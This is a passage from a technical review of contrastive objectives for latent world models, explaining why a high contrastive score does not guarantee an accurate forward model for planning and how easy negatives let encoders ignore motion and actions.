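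The counterexample is limited, because a robot that explores widely will usually produce means that do not all lie on one sphere, and a Gaussian F trained on enough of its data should then have only one optimum. Even then, a wrong F may score so close to the best that training can't distinguish them. Suppose the true means are −1, 0 and 1, the true width is 0.1, and each set contains all three contexts. An F of the correct width that predicts −1.2, 0 and 1.2 has a contrastive score less than 0.0001 nats below the best, but its average log-likelihood is 1.33 nats below the best.

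The difference in score is tiny because the true distributions barely overlap. A next latent near 1 almost certainly came from the third context, and F assigns it to that context whether its curve is centred on 1 or 1.2. Errors in F's predictions affect the score only where different contexts could plausibly have led to the same next latent. If the dynamics are nearly deterministic and the negatives are far apart, the uniqueness result still holds but is of little practical help.

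### Probability where no data fall

The coverage condition also relies on F being a single Gaussian. A more flexible F, such as a mixture of several bell curves, can be wrong even if the true means fill an open region. Let g be any distribution over latents that the encoder never produces, and let

$$F(z' \mid c) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(z' \mid c) + \varepsilon\, g(z' \mid c)$$

At every next latent in the data, g is zero and F is (1 − ε) times the true density. This factor is the same in every context, so it cancels in the score whether ε is 0.1 or 0.99. g can also differ between contexts.

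The likelihood term falls by −ln(1 − ε), which is only 0.105 nats for ε = 0.1. However, a rollout that samples from F has a 10% chance of leaving the data at each step. After ten steps, only 35% of rollouts have stayed within the data, and the others have continued from latents that F never received in training. If a planner uses the mean of F instead of samples, a 10% share of the probability placed 50 units away moves that mean by about 5 units.

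The latent space may have plenty of empty room for this. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, but PC3's encoder represents it with three numbers. If the images contain no other variation, the latents lie on a surface in three-dimensional space, leaving nearly all of that space empty.

Ryu and colleagues add a "none of these" option to the test, which removes the unknown factor. But their theorem determines the critic only at next latents that the negatives can include, so the critic can still have any value elsewhere.

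An optimal score is less constrained when the candidates in a test have more in common. In the action-identification test of Lee and colleagues, every candidate action shares the same history and next latent, so an optimal score can include any term that depends only on them. A forward model trained as this critic could therefore score optimally and still be wrong about where the robot usually ends up from a given starting point, provided it was right about how the choice of action changes the odds of each outcome. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by training the forward model on prediction error.

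### Predictions in the wrong units

Many contrastive methods don't use a probability density as the critic. Van den Oord and colleagues used

$$f(z', c) = z'^{\top} W c$$

which is the dot product of the next latent and the vector Wc, where W is the learned matrix. They call Wc the prediction. The name suggests that it estimates the next latent, but the score doesn't require this.

Suppose the next latent is (3, 1) and the prediction is (2, 1). The dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Now let the encoder multiply the first coordinate of every latent by 10, and let the predictor divide the first coordinate of its output by 10. The latent becomes (30, 1), the prediction becomes (0.2, 1), and the dot product is still 7. If this happens for every pair, the score is the same. But a rollout would now feed 0.2 into a model whose inputs in that coordinate are usually around 30.

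More generally, for any invertible matrix A, replacing each latent z′ with Az′ and each prediction v with (Aᵀ)⁻¹v leaves all the dot products between predictions and latents unchanged. Most choices of A transform the latents and the predictions differently, so the two end up in different coordinates.

When F is a Gaussian density, its predictions scale with the latents. Suppose each latent is a single number and the encoder doubles it. F must then double its predictions and its width to match, which halves all its densities. The halving lowers the likelihood term by 0.69 nats but cancels in the contrastive score, which is why Shu and colleagues call that score "geometry-invariant". With a dot product, doubling the latents instead means halving the predictions.

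When the predictions of a Gaussian F all have the same length, F is equivalent to a dot-product critic with the prediction μ/σ², because z′ · μ/σ² is the only part of ln F that involves both the context and the next latent. The score in PC3's example depended only on μ/σ², so it could not separate μ from σ².

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, for a broad class of dot-product models, two models that give the same probabilities in every set of candidates can differ only by a linear change. In their proof, the odds between any two candidates are the same in both models, so the dot product of the prediction with the difference between the two candidates' vectors is also the same. If the vectors have M coordinates, M independent differences give M linear equations. Solving them gives one model's predictions as a fixed matrix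 times the other's, and a similar argument applies to the candidates' vectors.

For the proof to work, the candidates must vary enough to give M independent differences, which takes at least M + 1 candidates. This resembles the coverage condition for Gaussians, but the conclusion is weaker. Varied data still allow every model related to the first by an invertible matrix, rather than only the true dynamics as in the Gaussian case.

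Roeder and colleagues observed this linear freedom when they trained a word-embedding model twice on the same text, with two coordinates per vector so that they could plot the results. The two plots had different shapes, but a single linear transformation brought one close to the other. The difference hardly matters for a classifier or other network that takes the vectors as input, because its first layer can learn to undo the transformation.

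But a planner measures the distance between the predicted latent and the goal latent, and a linear change can make that distance meaningless. A similar problem arises in recommender-style models, which fit a table of numbers with the dot products of two sets of vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that the dot products can be unique while cosine similarity, which compares only the vectors' directions, gives arbitrary results. This again happens because stretching one set of vectors along some coordinates and shrinking the other to match leaves the dot products unchanged.

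*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the fault lies in the training and proves that this rescaling is impossible if all the vectors must have length 1. This restriction would help a forward model. If the latents cover the whole unit sphere, a linear change that keeps their lengths at 1 can only rotate or reflect them, and the matrix for such a change equals its own inverse transpose. The predictions therefore undergo the same change as the latents and stay in the same units. Because their length is also fixed at 1, they can't be a hundred times too long.

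Another solution is to use a network separate from the critic as the forward model. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with a contrastive term that uses a learned matrix in the same way as van den Oord and colleagues. The matrix compares the current state and the actions that follow with patches of a future image. The separate network predicts the next latent, and a KL term trains it to match the distribution that the encoder produces after receiving the next image. The imagined rollouts use this network, so the linear freedom in the critic does not affect their units. The agent matched Dreamer on three control tasks with plain backgrounds and did substantially better when natural video played behind the robot.

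### Scores that are almost optimal

Roeder's theorem applies to models whose probabilities are exactly equal, which training never achieves. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the theorem does not extend to nearly equal probabilities. It constructs pairs of dot-product models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, but whose vectors are not related by any linear transformation.

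In this construction, all the candidates' vectors have the same length, and each context's vector points most nearly towards the correct candidate. The second model shuffles the candidates' directions and moves each context's vector to keep its angle with the correct candidate the same. When the candidates' vectors are short, the two models give noticeably different probabilities to the wrong candidates. As the vectors grow longer, both models give the correct candidate a probability close to 1, and the difference in probabilities disappears. Lengthening the vectors doesn't change their directions, so the directions still differ between the models as much as before.

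In PC3's example, too, the correct answer gets nearly all the probability as η grows, and large changes to the model then make almost no difference to the score. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between some image classifiers that performed similarly well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar vectors, so large models may be less arbitrary in practice than the theorem permits.

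The same group later worked out how much a small difference in probabilities does guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, call the critic's values logits and measure the squared distance between the logits of two models. If neither model gives any candidate a probability below τ, this squared distance is at most

$$\frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}$$

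times the KL divergence between the models. With 256 possible answers, τ can't exceed 1/256, so the multiplier is at least 31,000. A divergence of 0.001 nats, which would be hard to notice in a training curve, then guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 31. The multiplier is larger still for a confident model, because τ is smaller.

In one set of experiments, a student network learned to imitate a teacher network. When the student copied the teacher's probabilities, it often did not preserve concepts that a linear classifier could detect in the teacher's vectors. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better.

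## What happens when a planner uses such a model?

A planner that uses such a model may choose bad actions. It measures how far F's predicted latents are from a goal and feeds them back into F, so it needs accurate predictions, which a high contrastive score does not guarantee. The clearest evidence comes from a simulated pendulum, where two forward models with the same encoder had almost identical contrastive scores. The one trained on the likelihood term held the pendulum near upright 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the one trained on the contrastive score.

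### What the planner needs from F

In the matching test, the next latent is given, and F only has to help identify the context that led to it. A planner has to use F to produce the next latent.

PC3 plans with a method called iLQR, the iterative linear quadratic regulator. At each step, the plan incurs a cost of

$$\alpha\,|z - z_{\text{goal}}|^2 + \beta\,|u|^2$$

where u is the action, and α and β set how much distance from the goal matters compared with effort. Levine, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction, Consistency, Curvature*, the paper that introduced PCC, describe how iLQR looks for actions with a low total cost:

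1. Draw a random sequence of actions and roll it out with F.
2. Around each point of the rollout, replace F with a straight-line approximation. Its slopes give the effect of a small change in the latent or the action on the next latent.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the changes to the actions that reduce the total cost most. There is a formula for them, because the approximate dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.
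4. Roll out the improved actions with F, and repeat from step 2.

The robot carries out the first action and then replans. The straight-line approximation is accurate only if F bends slowly, so PC3 also penalises curvature in F during training.

F's predicted latent has to be close to the one the encoder would produce from the real next image, because the cost compares the prediction with the encoder's goal latent and the next step of the rollout takes the prediction as its input. F's slopes also matter, since iLQR uses them to calculate how much to change each action.

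Some planners use estimated reward instead of distance to a goal latent. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, add up learned estimates of the reward along the rollout and after it. These estimates still take F's predictions as input. Early in training, when F is inaccurate, they plan only one step ahead, then gradually lengthen the horizon.

### How much a wrong model can cost

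Shu and colleagues proved a limit on the harm that an inaccurate F can do. Let R be the average KL divergence from the true distribution of the next latent to the one F predicts. For a plan of T steps, their Lemma 2 states that

$$\text{real cost of the plan chosen with } F \;-\; \text{lowest possible real cost} \;\le\; 2\lambda\sqrt{2R}$$

$$\lambda = T^2\, c_{\max}\, \bar U$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. $\bar U$ is the size of the range of actions, and it accounts for plans made of actions that are rare in the training data.

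An example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose that, for every action sequence, the cost predicted with F is within 3 of the real cost. If the best plan has a real cost of 10, its predicted cost is at most 13. The planner will choose a different plan only if that plan's predicted cost is no higher, so its real cost is at most 16. The chosen plan's real cost therefore exceeds the best plan's by at most 6, which is twice the largest error in predicted cost.

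The rest of the proof shows that this error is at most λ√(2R). R limits how far the probabilities under F can be from the true ones at a single step, and the square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a difference in probabilities. F can go wrong at any of T steps, and each mistake can affect up to T costs because it gives every later step a wrong starting point. This is why λ grows with the square of the horizon.

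The lemma is a good argument for the likelihood term. R equals the average log-density of the next latent under the true latent dynamics, minus its average log-density under F. The second average is the likelihood term, so training F to maximise it with a fixed encoder minimises R. Contrastive training does not bound R. In the previous section's table of Gaussian models with different widths, every row had the same contrastive score, but R ranged from zero for the correct model to about 4,900 nats for the one that predicted ±100.

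This does not prove that a model with a large R will fail, because the lemma gives only a very loose upper bound. PC3's pendulum tasks last 100 steps, so no plan's total cost can exceed 100 $c_{\max}$. If $\bar U$ is 1, the bound falls below that maximum only when R is less than 0.0000125 nats. Shu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each next latent, mainly to prevent collapse. For three-dimensional latents, this noise limits the likelihood term to 2.65 nats. Their full models reached 2.13 nats, so we estimate their R at about 0.5 nats. These models planned well, although the lemma guarantees nothing at that value.

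Some errors that raise R are also harmless. Suppose F predicts the centre of the next latent's distribution correctly, but its bell curve is a tenth as wide as the true one. R is then 47 nats per latent coordinate. A planner like iLQR, which works from the centre of F's distribution, would choose the same actions as it would with the true dynamics.

A plan can still succeed with wrong centres if the planner uses them differently. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trained a forward model without requiring its predictions to match the next latents, only that a second network, the value function, could estimate the distance to the goal from each prediction. The error in the predicted latents was orders of magnitude larger than with ordinary training, but the average success rate over 17 datasets was 63.2%, against 32.9% for the strongest comparable method without a planner. Forcing the predictions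 to match the real latents lowered success. However, the value function was trained on F's own predictions, so it could estimate the distance to the goal wherever F placed them. PC3's planner instead measures the distance from F's prediction to an encoded photograph, and contrastive training does not make those two coincide.

A low average error does not guarantee success either. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports on several models trained in the same way from different random starting points. On a block-pushing task, their prediction losses were within 8% of each other, while their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. The researchers measured the loss on an expert's trajectories, but a planner also tries out actions that no expert would take.

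### A ten-step rollout

The turntable from the previous section shows how a forward model with the best possible score goes wrong over several steps. The turntable's latent lies on a circle of radius 1, and the action is the angle it rotates by. As in PC3, training adds a little noise to the next latent but not to the current one. The true mean of the next latent is the current latent rotated by the action, so every true mean has length 1.

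Suppose F rotates the latent correctly but also multiplies it by 1.5, and its variance is 1.5 times the true variance. This F belongs to the scaled family from the previous section, so its contrastive score exactly equals that of the true dynamics. With noise of width 0.1, R is 8.4 nats.

After the first step, the predicted latent has length 1.5. If F applies the same rule to this unfamiliar input, the length becomes 2.25, and so on. The table compares this model with one that multiplies by 1.01 and also has the best possible score.

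| Steps | True length | Length predicted by F, scaling by 1.5 | Length predicted by F, scaling by 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.6 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 58 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 3,325 | 1.22 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives a general rule for this growth. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a one-step prediction is wrong by at most ε, and one step can multiply the distance between two latents by at most L, the error after H steps can grow roughly like

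$$\frac{\varepsilon\, L^H}{L-1}$$

On the turntable, ε is 0.5, L is 1.5 and H is 10, which gives 57.7. The actual error is 56.7. If L is below 1, each step shrinks earlier errors, so the accumulated error levels off.

The predicted direction is still right, and for some purposes that is enough. After ten steps, every prediction has the same length, about 58, whatever the actions were. If φ is the angle between the prediction and the goal, the squared distance between them is

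$$58^2 + 1 - 2 \times 58\cos\varphi$$

A smaller angle always gives a smaller distance, so a planner that compares only the final latents of ten-step plans, and ignores effort, will rank all the plans correctly. Replanning also helps, because each new plan starts from a real latent.

The predicted distances themselves, however, are far from the real ones. The model predicts a distance of about 57 for a plan that ends exactly at the goal and about 59 for one that ends on the opposite side of the circle, while the real distances are 0 and 2. A robot that keeps planning until the predicted distance falls below a small threshold would therefore never stop planning.

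F also changes the balance between distance and effort. Suppose one plan turns the table all the way to the goal for a total action cost of 3, while another stops 30 degrees short for a cost of 1. If we add only the final squared distance to the action cost, the true totals are 3 and 1.27, so stopping short is better. F multiplies the second plan's squared distance by 58, from 0.27 to about 15.5, so the planner chooses the full turn.

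If the planner sums the cost over all steps, as in PC3, the exaggeration also gives later steps more weight. The tenth step counts 38 times as much as the first. Suppose the turntable starts a quarter turn from the goal. Plan A turns to the goal at once, stays there through the ninth step and turns away on the tenth. Plan B waits for seven steps and then turns to the goal. Ignoring effort, plan A's real cost is 2 and plan B's is 14, but a planner using F would choose plan B.

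These calculations assume that F treats a latent of length 7.6 the same way as one of length 1. A neural network trained only on latents of length 1 could output almost anything for a latent of length 7.6. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) calls the predictions that a rollout feeds back "fake inputs", and avoids them by training a model to predict several steps ahead directly. The mismatch also affects models trained on prediction error. *CARE-WM* (2026) notes that such models normally receive encoded observations during training and their own predictions during planning. If their one-step predictions are accurate, these inputs at least start out close to real latents, whereas the first prediction on the turntable is already half a radius off the circle.

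### The pendulum experiments

Shu and colleagues were the first to show that this kind of training damages planning. They used a simulated pendulum, which the planner sees only through pairs of images and controls only by applying torque at its joint. In the balance task, the pendulum starts within 30 degrees of upright. In the swing-up task, it starts hanging straight down, and the motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the planner has to build up speed by swinging it back and forth. The score in both tasks is the percentage of time the pendulum spends within 30 degrees of upright.

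In the most informative test, they froze the encoder of a trained PC3 model and retrained F, once without the likelihood term and once without the contrastive score. The results are averages over ten models per setting, and the values of R follow from the limit of 2.65 nats on the likelihood term.

| Objective for F | Contrastive score | Likelihood term | R | Balance | Swing-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
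| Contrastive score | 4.57 | −21.93 | 24.6 | 46.8% | 18.1% |
| Likelihood term | 4.60 | 2.17 | 0.5 | 90.9% | 50.1% |

The two objectives produced forward models that did about equally well on the matching test. Likelihood training gave a slightly higher contrastive score than contrastive training did. But the likelihood terms differ by 24.1 nats, so the likelihood-trained model assigned about 30 billion times more density, on a geometric average, to the latents that actually occurred.

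An F with perfect centres would have a likelihood as low as −21.93 if its curves were only about a fifth as wide as the noise, so the likelihood alone does not show that the predictions were in the wrong place. But iLQR works from the centres, so narrow curves alone could not have halved the time spent balancing. The predicted latents, or the slopes that iLQR takes from them, must have been wrong too.

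The differences in control are 44 and 32 percentage points, and the standard errors are all below 4. The relative drop was larger in swing-up, where time at the goal fell by nearly two thirds. This fits the explanation that errors grow, because swinging up requires a longer plan, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the pendulum in the balance task starts inside the goal region, so even a poor planner spends some time there.

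Shu and colleagues also trained E and F together from the start, leaving out one or more terms.

| Training | Mean squared length of the latents | Contrastive score | Likelihood term | Balance | Swing-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PC3 | 16.2 | 4.58 | 2.13 | 99.1% | 58.4% |
| No likelihood term | 101.5 | 5.03 | −4.87 | 31.1% | 7.5% |
| No likelihood term and no noise | 10.5 | 5.07 | −4.13 | 34.6% | 17.8% |

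Removing the likelihood term raised the contrastive score but made control much worse. Choosing among these models by contrastive score would therefore have meant rejecting the only one that worked well.

This experiment is less informative about F, because the encoder changed as well. Without the likelihood term, the latents became about 2.5 times as long. That multiplies the squared distances in the planner's cost by about six, which changes the balance between distance and effort even if F is perfect. Length is probably not the main problem, since the latents in the last row were slightly shorter than PC3's and control was still poor. But the encoder may have arranged the latents badly in some other way.

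The frozen encoder removes this doubt because both versions of F used the same latents and goal latent. They were also trained with the same noise and curvature penalty. They differed only in whether training used the contrastive score or the likelihood term, so that choice must account for the difference in control.

Comparing the two experiments also confirms that R predicts control poorly when the encoders differ. Joint training without the likelihood term gave an R of about 7.5 nats, much lower than the 24.6 of the contrastive model with the frozen encoder, yet its control was worse. The likelihood term does not fully explain the differences in control either, since the retrained likelihood model did somewhat worse than full PC3 on both tasks despite its slightly higher likelihood.

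### One pendulum and one planner

The frozen-encoder test covers only one simulated system, with three-dimensional latents, and one type of planner. iLQR may be especially sensitive to errors in F because it uses F's derivatives as well as its predictions. A planner that samples many action sequences and keeps the best needs only to rank them correctly, which the turntable's F could sometimes allow. Shu and colleagues left other planners to future work.

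Other methods provide some indirect evidence. PCC has a decoder and no contrastive score, but its training also includes a term, similar to the likelihood term, that pulls F's predictions towards the encoded next image. Levine and colleagues removed that term and measured the percentage of time spent at the goal on four simulated systems.

| System | Full PCC | Without the term |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 35.7% | 0.0% |
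| Pendulum | 58.7% | 52.3% |
| Pole on a moving cart | 54.3% | 5.1% |
| Three-link arm | 18.8% | 9.1% |

F was still trained to make predictions that decoded to the right image, but planning requires predictions that F can use as its next input. The pendulum was affected least, so it may not be an unusually fragile test of forward models. These results show that planning benefits from accurate latents, though they don't test contrastive training.

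Later work built on PC3 without repeating its test. *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (Nguyen, Shu and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the PC3 paper, applied the method to a Dreamer-style agent on six simulated control tasks. It repeated the argument that the contrastive score alone does not make F accurate, and kept the likelihood term at a tenth of the contrastive term's weight. Its ablations removed each of the two contrastive terms in turn, but never the likelihood term. *Learn Proportional Derivative Controllable Latent Space from Pixels* (Wang, Kobilarov and Hager, 2021) also used the full PC3 objective. Its controller sets each action from the gap between the current latent and the goal latent, without a rollout, so it would not directly reveal errors in F.

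A forward model trained contrastively can still be good enough to plan with. *Learning Predictive Representations for Deformable Objects Using Contrastive Estimation* (2020) jointly trained an encoder and a forward model with InfoNCE and used them for planning. This method did better than every baseline, including a model with a decoder and one that also learned to infer the action from two successive latents. It kept its lead when the scene's appearance was randomised. The comparison doesn't show that the contrastive objective made the forward model more accurate, because each method also learned its own encoder, and a better encoder could make up for a less accurate forward model.

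## Why do easy negatives let a model score well while ignoring motion and actions?

Random negatives usually come from completely different situations, so a model can reject almost all of them by recognising roughly where the robot is. Learning how things move, or what the action changes, then adds very little to the contrastive score. The correct model still scores higher, unlike in the exact ties between optima described earlier, but the difference may be too small to influence training. The usual remedy is to choose negatives that match the true pair in everything except what the model should learn, such as other actions the robot could have taken from the same starting point.

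### What the action adds to the score

Suppose there are 65,536 possible next latents, all equally common. The current latent narrows the next one down to four, and the action decides which of the four occurs. A forward model that has learned all of this gives the correct next latent a probability of 1. A model that ignores the action gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, and it is useless for planning because it predicts the same outcomes for every action.

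In PC3's arrangement with K = 256, each row compares the true context with 255 negative contexts. The action helps only if a negative has a current latent that could have led to the next latent in question and an action that rules it out. A random negative fits this description with probability 3/65,536, so the chance that a row contains one is about

$$255 \times \frac{3}{65{,}536} = 0.0117$$

or one row in 86. In such a row, the first model gives the true context a share of 1. The second can't tell the two contexts apart and gives each a share of 1/2, which costs it ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On average, learning the action's effect therefore raises the contrastive score by 0.0117 × 0.69, or 0.008 nats.

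The two models score 5.542 and 5.534 nats, against a ceiling of 5.55. Both fall short of the ceiling because a negative occasionally leads to the same next latent as the true context. The scores differ by only 0.008 nats, while the likelihood term rises from ln(1/4) to ln 1, a gain of 1.39 nats, or about 170 times that difference. The contrastive gap is small because only about three of the 256 rows in a batch make the action useful to F.

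The gain is small because the current latent alone provides ln 16,384, or 9.70 nats, of information about the next latent, which is already far above the ceiling. Adding more random negatives increases the gain slowly, from 0.12 nats with sets of 4,096 to 0.95 nats with sets of 65,536. Choosing the negatives well is much more efficient. If the test offers just four contexts, with the same current latent but different actions, the model that ignores the action scores 0 and the model that uses it scores ln 4, the full 1.39 nats.

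### Objects that never move

Li points out that a contrastive encoder only needs to keep the information that distinguishes the correct future from the alternatives. Discarding the rest is an advantage if it is background, but the encoder may also discard the moving parts of the scene.

Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021), in *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, produced this failure with a small change to a task. Five objects start at random positions on a 5 by 5 grid, and each action moves one of them. The model's encoder produces a short vector for each object, and its forward model predicts how these vectors change. They had the forward model predict ten steps ahead and measured Hits@1, the percentage of cases in which the correct latent was closer to the prediction than any other candidate. The model scored 100%, but the score fell to 12% when they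 fixed two of the five objects in place.

The two fixed objects can be arranged in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, and their arrangement stays the same throughout each episode. A negative from another random episode has a different arrangement 599 times out of 600. So the encoder could satisfy the contrastive part of the training by recording where the fixed objects were and ignoring the three other objects. Plots of the latents confirmed that it had done so.

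This model does not use InfoNCE. Its loss, which training minimises, is

$$d(\hat z', z') + \max\left(0,\; 1 - d(\bar z, z)\right)$$

where d is a scaled squared distance, ẑ′ is F's prediction, z′ is the actual next latent, z is the current latent and z̄ is a negative. The second term is a hinge, which pushes unrelated latents apart until they are a distance of 1 from each other and then stops. The first term trains F directly on prediction error, so the model already had the kind of term that PC3 adds to make F accurate.

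The likelihood term didn't help, because the failure was in the encoder. If the latents describe only objects that never move, F can predict them perfectly by predicting no change. F may then be faithful to the true latent dynamics, but those dynamics don't include anything the robot can affect. A likelihood term can correct F's errors in predicting the next latent, but it can't restore information that the encoder has left out.

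Biza and colleagues solved the problem by drawing half of the negatives from the same episode. The fixed objects are in the same place in these negatives, so the encoder has to represent the moving ones to tell the states apart. Hits@1 rose to 95%, and to 74% in a similar task with 3D cubes. (These figures are from the paper's text. Its results table gives 14% before the change, and 96% and 68% after it.) Drawing every negative from the same episode could make the encoder ignore the fixed objects, since it would have no reason to record them.

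They also tried a different kind of hard negative on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. Every episode in the original data began at the start of the game and lasted ten random actions, so how far the game had progressed was often enough to tell two states apart. Taking each negative from the same time step of another episode removed this clue and roughly doubled Hits@1 at ten steps. In a separate test on more varied Pong data, raising the number of random negatives from 1 to 4,096 made no significant difference. Their loss averages over the negatives, so this result doesn't directly apply to InfoNCE, where adding negatives also raises the upper limit on the mutual information estimate.

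The same shortcut does occur with InfoNCE, however. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, trained an encoder on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. The encoder had to match states from the same game and reject states from other games. Each game had its own walls, so the encoder could match states by the walls alone. Its accuracy was close to 100%, but distances between its latents were a poor measure of how many moves separated two states.

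Their remedy was to include several pairs from each game in every batch, so that some negatives share the same walls. If X and X⁺ are an earlier and a later state from one game, and C is the layout of the walls, the ideal version of this test measures

$$I(X; X^+ \mid C) = I(X; X^+) - I(X^+; C)$$

where I is mutual information. The equation holds because the earlier state already shows the walls. The ordinary contrastive score estimates a lower bound on the first term on the right, which the walls can inflate. Negatives with the same walls subtract their contribution.

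The method also helped when nothing stayed completely fixed. A few turns of a Rubik's Cube leave many stickers in place, and counting the stickers that differ was enough to classify pairs of states with 90% accuracy. With negatives from the same game, the latents became good enough to solve every test cube by always moving to the neighbouring state whose latent was closest to the goal's. The solutions were very long, at around 400 moves. These experiments used the known rules of each puzzle instead of a forward model, so they show only how the choice of negatives affects the encoder.

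### A metric with the same weakness

Hits@1 is also a matching test, so easy candidates can inflate it just as easy negatives inflate the contrastive score. In the Atari experiments, each test case included the correct state and 99 states from other episodes. Biza and colleagues collected more varied data by letting a trained agent play for a random number of steps before the ten random actions began. Hits@1 at ten steps rose from 9% to 42% in Pong and from 17% to 97% in Space Invaders, although they had expected prediction to become harder.

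Part of this rise could be real improvement, because the new training set also had ten times as many episodes. But varied data also make the test easier. If the candidates come from different stages of Space Invaders, a model may be able to pick the right one by counting the remaining aliens, without tracking where the player's ship has gone.

They therefore introduced a second metric, which draws all the candidates from the same episode. The Space Invaders model that had scored 96% on ordinary Hits@1 scored 17.5% on this test. Guessing would score around 10%, because an episode has only about ten states. Training with half the negatives from the same episode raised the within-episode score to 37.7% but lowered the ordinary one to 47%. Choosing between the two models by ordinary Hits@1 would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at following the game from moment to moment.

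In Pong, however, the harder, same-episode negatives reduced the within-episode score at ten steps from 67.7% to 54.5%. This is probably because random negatives in Pong already differ in ways that matter, such as the positions of the ball and paddles.

### Identifying the action

Negatives from the same episode make the encoder represent what moves, but not necessarily what the robot's action moved. Several methods from 2026 address this by having the model identify, from two successive latents, which action the robot took between them.

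Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, added such a test to the model of Maes and colleagues. A small network receives the current and next latents and outputs a guess at the action. The test compares this guess with all N actions in the batch, and gives action j the value

$$-\frac{|\text{guess} - a_j|^2}{0.1 \times \text{number of action coordinates}}$$

A contrastive loss then trains the extra network to give the true action the highest value. The forward model still learns from squared prediction error, and the extra network is discarded after training, so planning works as before.

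The original model guards against collapse by pushing the latents towards a Gaussian distribution, and the test replaces this safeguard. If the encoder collapses, the network receives the same input for every transition and can only make the same guess. Each action in the batch is the right answer exactly once, so the average loss cannot fall below ln N, the loss from random guessing.

They compared the two methods with the same planner and three training runs per task.

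| Task | Gaussian regulariser | Identifying the action |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Positioning a two-link arm (Reacher) | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube) | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Operating a drawer, window, buttons and cube (Scene) | 58.0% | 80.0% |

The improvement on Scene is larger than it looks, because random actions already succeeded about 52% of the time. On PushT, Boylan and Hokamp also tried a contrastive forward objective, which trains the model to identify the true next latent among others in the batch. The resulting model succeeded in only 62.5% of trials. Easy negatives may explain this, but Boylan and Hokamp didn't test that objective with other negatives.

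Predicting the action doesn't require a contrastive loss. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a network to predict the action directly, using squared error. In a simple world with several moving dots, their encoder used as many dimensions as the actions controlled and ignored a dot that moved by itself. But when Boylan and Hokamp tried this approach on Reacher, two of three runs collapsed, with success rates of 11.5% and 13.5%, while the contrastive version never fell below 64%. Many different sequences of arm movements end in similar positions, so predictions from even a good encoder may be only slightly better than always guessing the average action, in which case collapse increases the error only slightly.

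An encoder trained to identify the action can still leave out anything the action barely affects. On PushT, where the robot often moves without touching the block, a linear readout of the block's orientation from the latents explained 51% of its variance, compared with 79% with the Gaussian regulariser. The problem was worse on puzzles with a grid of buttons, where success fell from 50% to 34% on one grid and from 52% to 26% on another, although these were single training runs. On the first puzzle, the readout recovered the buttons' states almost perfectly with the Gaussian regulariser and no better than chance with action identification. Pressing any button produces nearly the same visible change, so the encoder can identify the action without recording which buttons are already on.

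### Alternatives from the same history

Actions from elsewhere in the batch can also be easy negatives. If the robot's next action is predictable from its recent movements, the model can reject most of these negatives without using the next latent. The test then does little to train the encoder to record what the action changed.

This is why Lee and colleagues use plausible alternatives. A second network learns, from the recorded data, the distribution of actions that follow each history, and supplies 32 alternatives from it. Let h be the history, a an action, β(a | h) the true distribution of actions in the data, and q(a | h) the distribution that supplies the alternatives. The optimal value of a candidate action is

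$$\ln p(z' \mid h, a) + \ln \frac{\beta(a \mid h)}{q(a \mid h)} + \text{any function of } h \text{ and } z'$$

If q matches β, the middle term is zero and the model can rank the actions only by how likely each one makes the observed next latent, so a model that ignores the next latent can't beat random guessing.

They retrained the model with three different sources of alternatives to test how much the source matters. They also trained separate networks to identify the action from the history alone, without the next latent. With 33 candidates, such a network could gain at most ln 33, or 3.50 nats, over random guessing. In the Ball-in-Cup task, the robot moves a cup with a ball attached by a string.

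| Source of alternatives | Gain without the next latent (Ball-in-Cup) | Gain without the next latent (Cube) | Planning success (Ball-in-Cup) | Planning success (Cube) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible action, equally likely | 3.49 | 3.50 | 23.3% | 60.9% |
| All actions in the data | 1.82 | 3.32 | 31.6% | 67.2% |
| Actions plausible after the same history | 0.99 | 1.22 | 39.3% | 73.6% |
| No action test | – | – | 27.1% | 62.7% |

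When the alternatives were drawn uniformly, a model could pass the test almost perfectly using only the history and the candidate actions. Models trained this way identified actions most accurately, but they planned worse than models trained without the test. Models trained with the most plausible alternatives identified actions less accurately but planned best. Because the three versions differed only in where the alternatives came from, this is the clearest evidence that the difficulty of the negatives matters.

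The learned alternatives were still imperfect, since the history and candidates alone gave gains of about 1 nat. But the trained scoring networks relied on the next latent. In the four environments with learned alternatives, they identified the action in 58% to 90% of cases. When Lee and colleagues swapped in the next latent from another transition, accuracy fell to 2% to 4%, roughly the 3% expected by chance.

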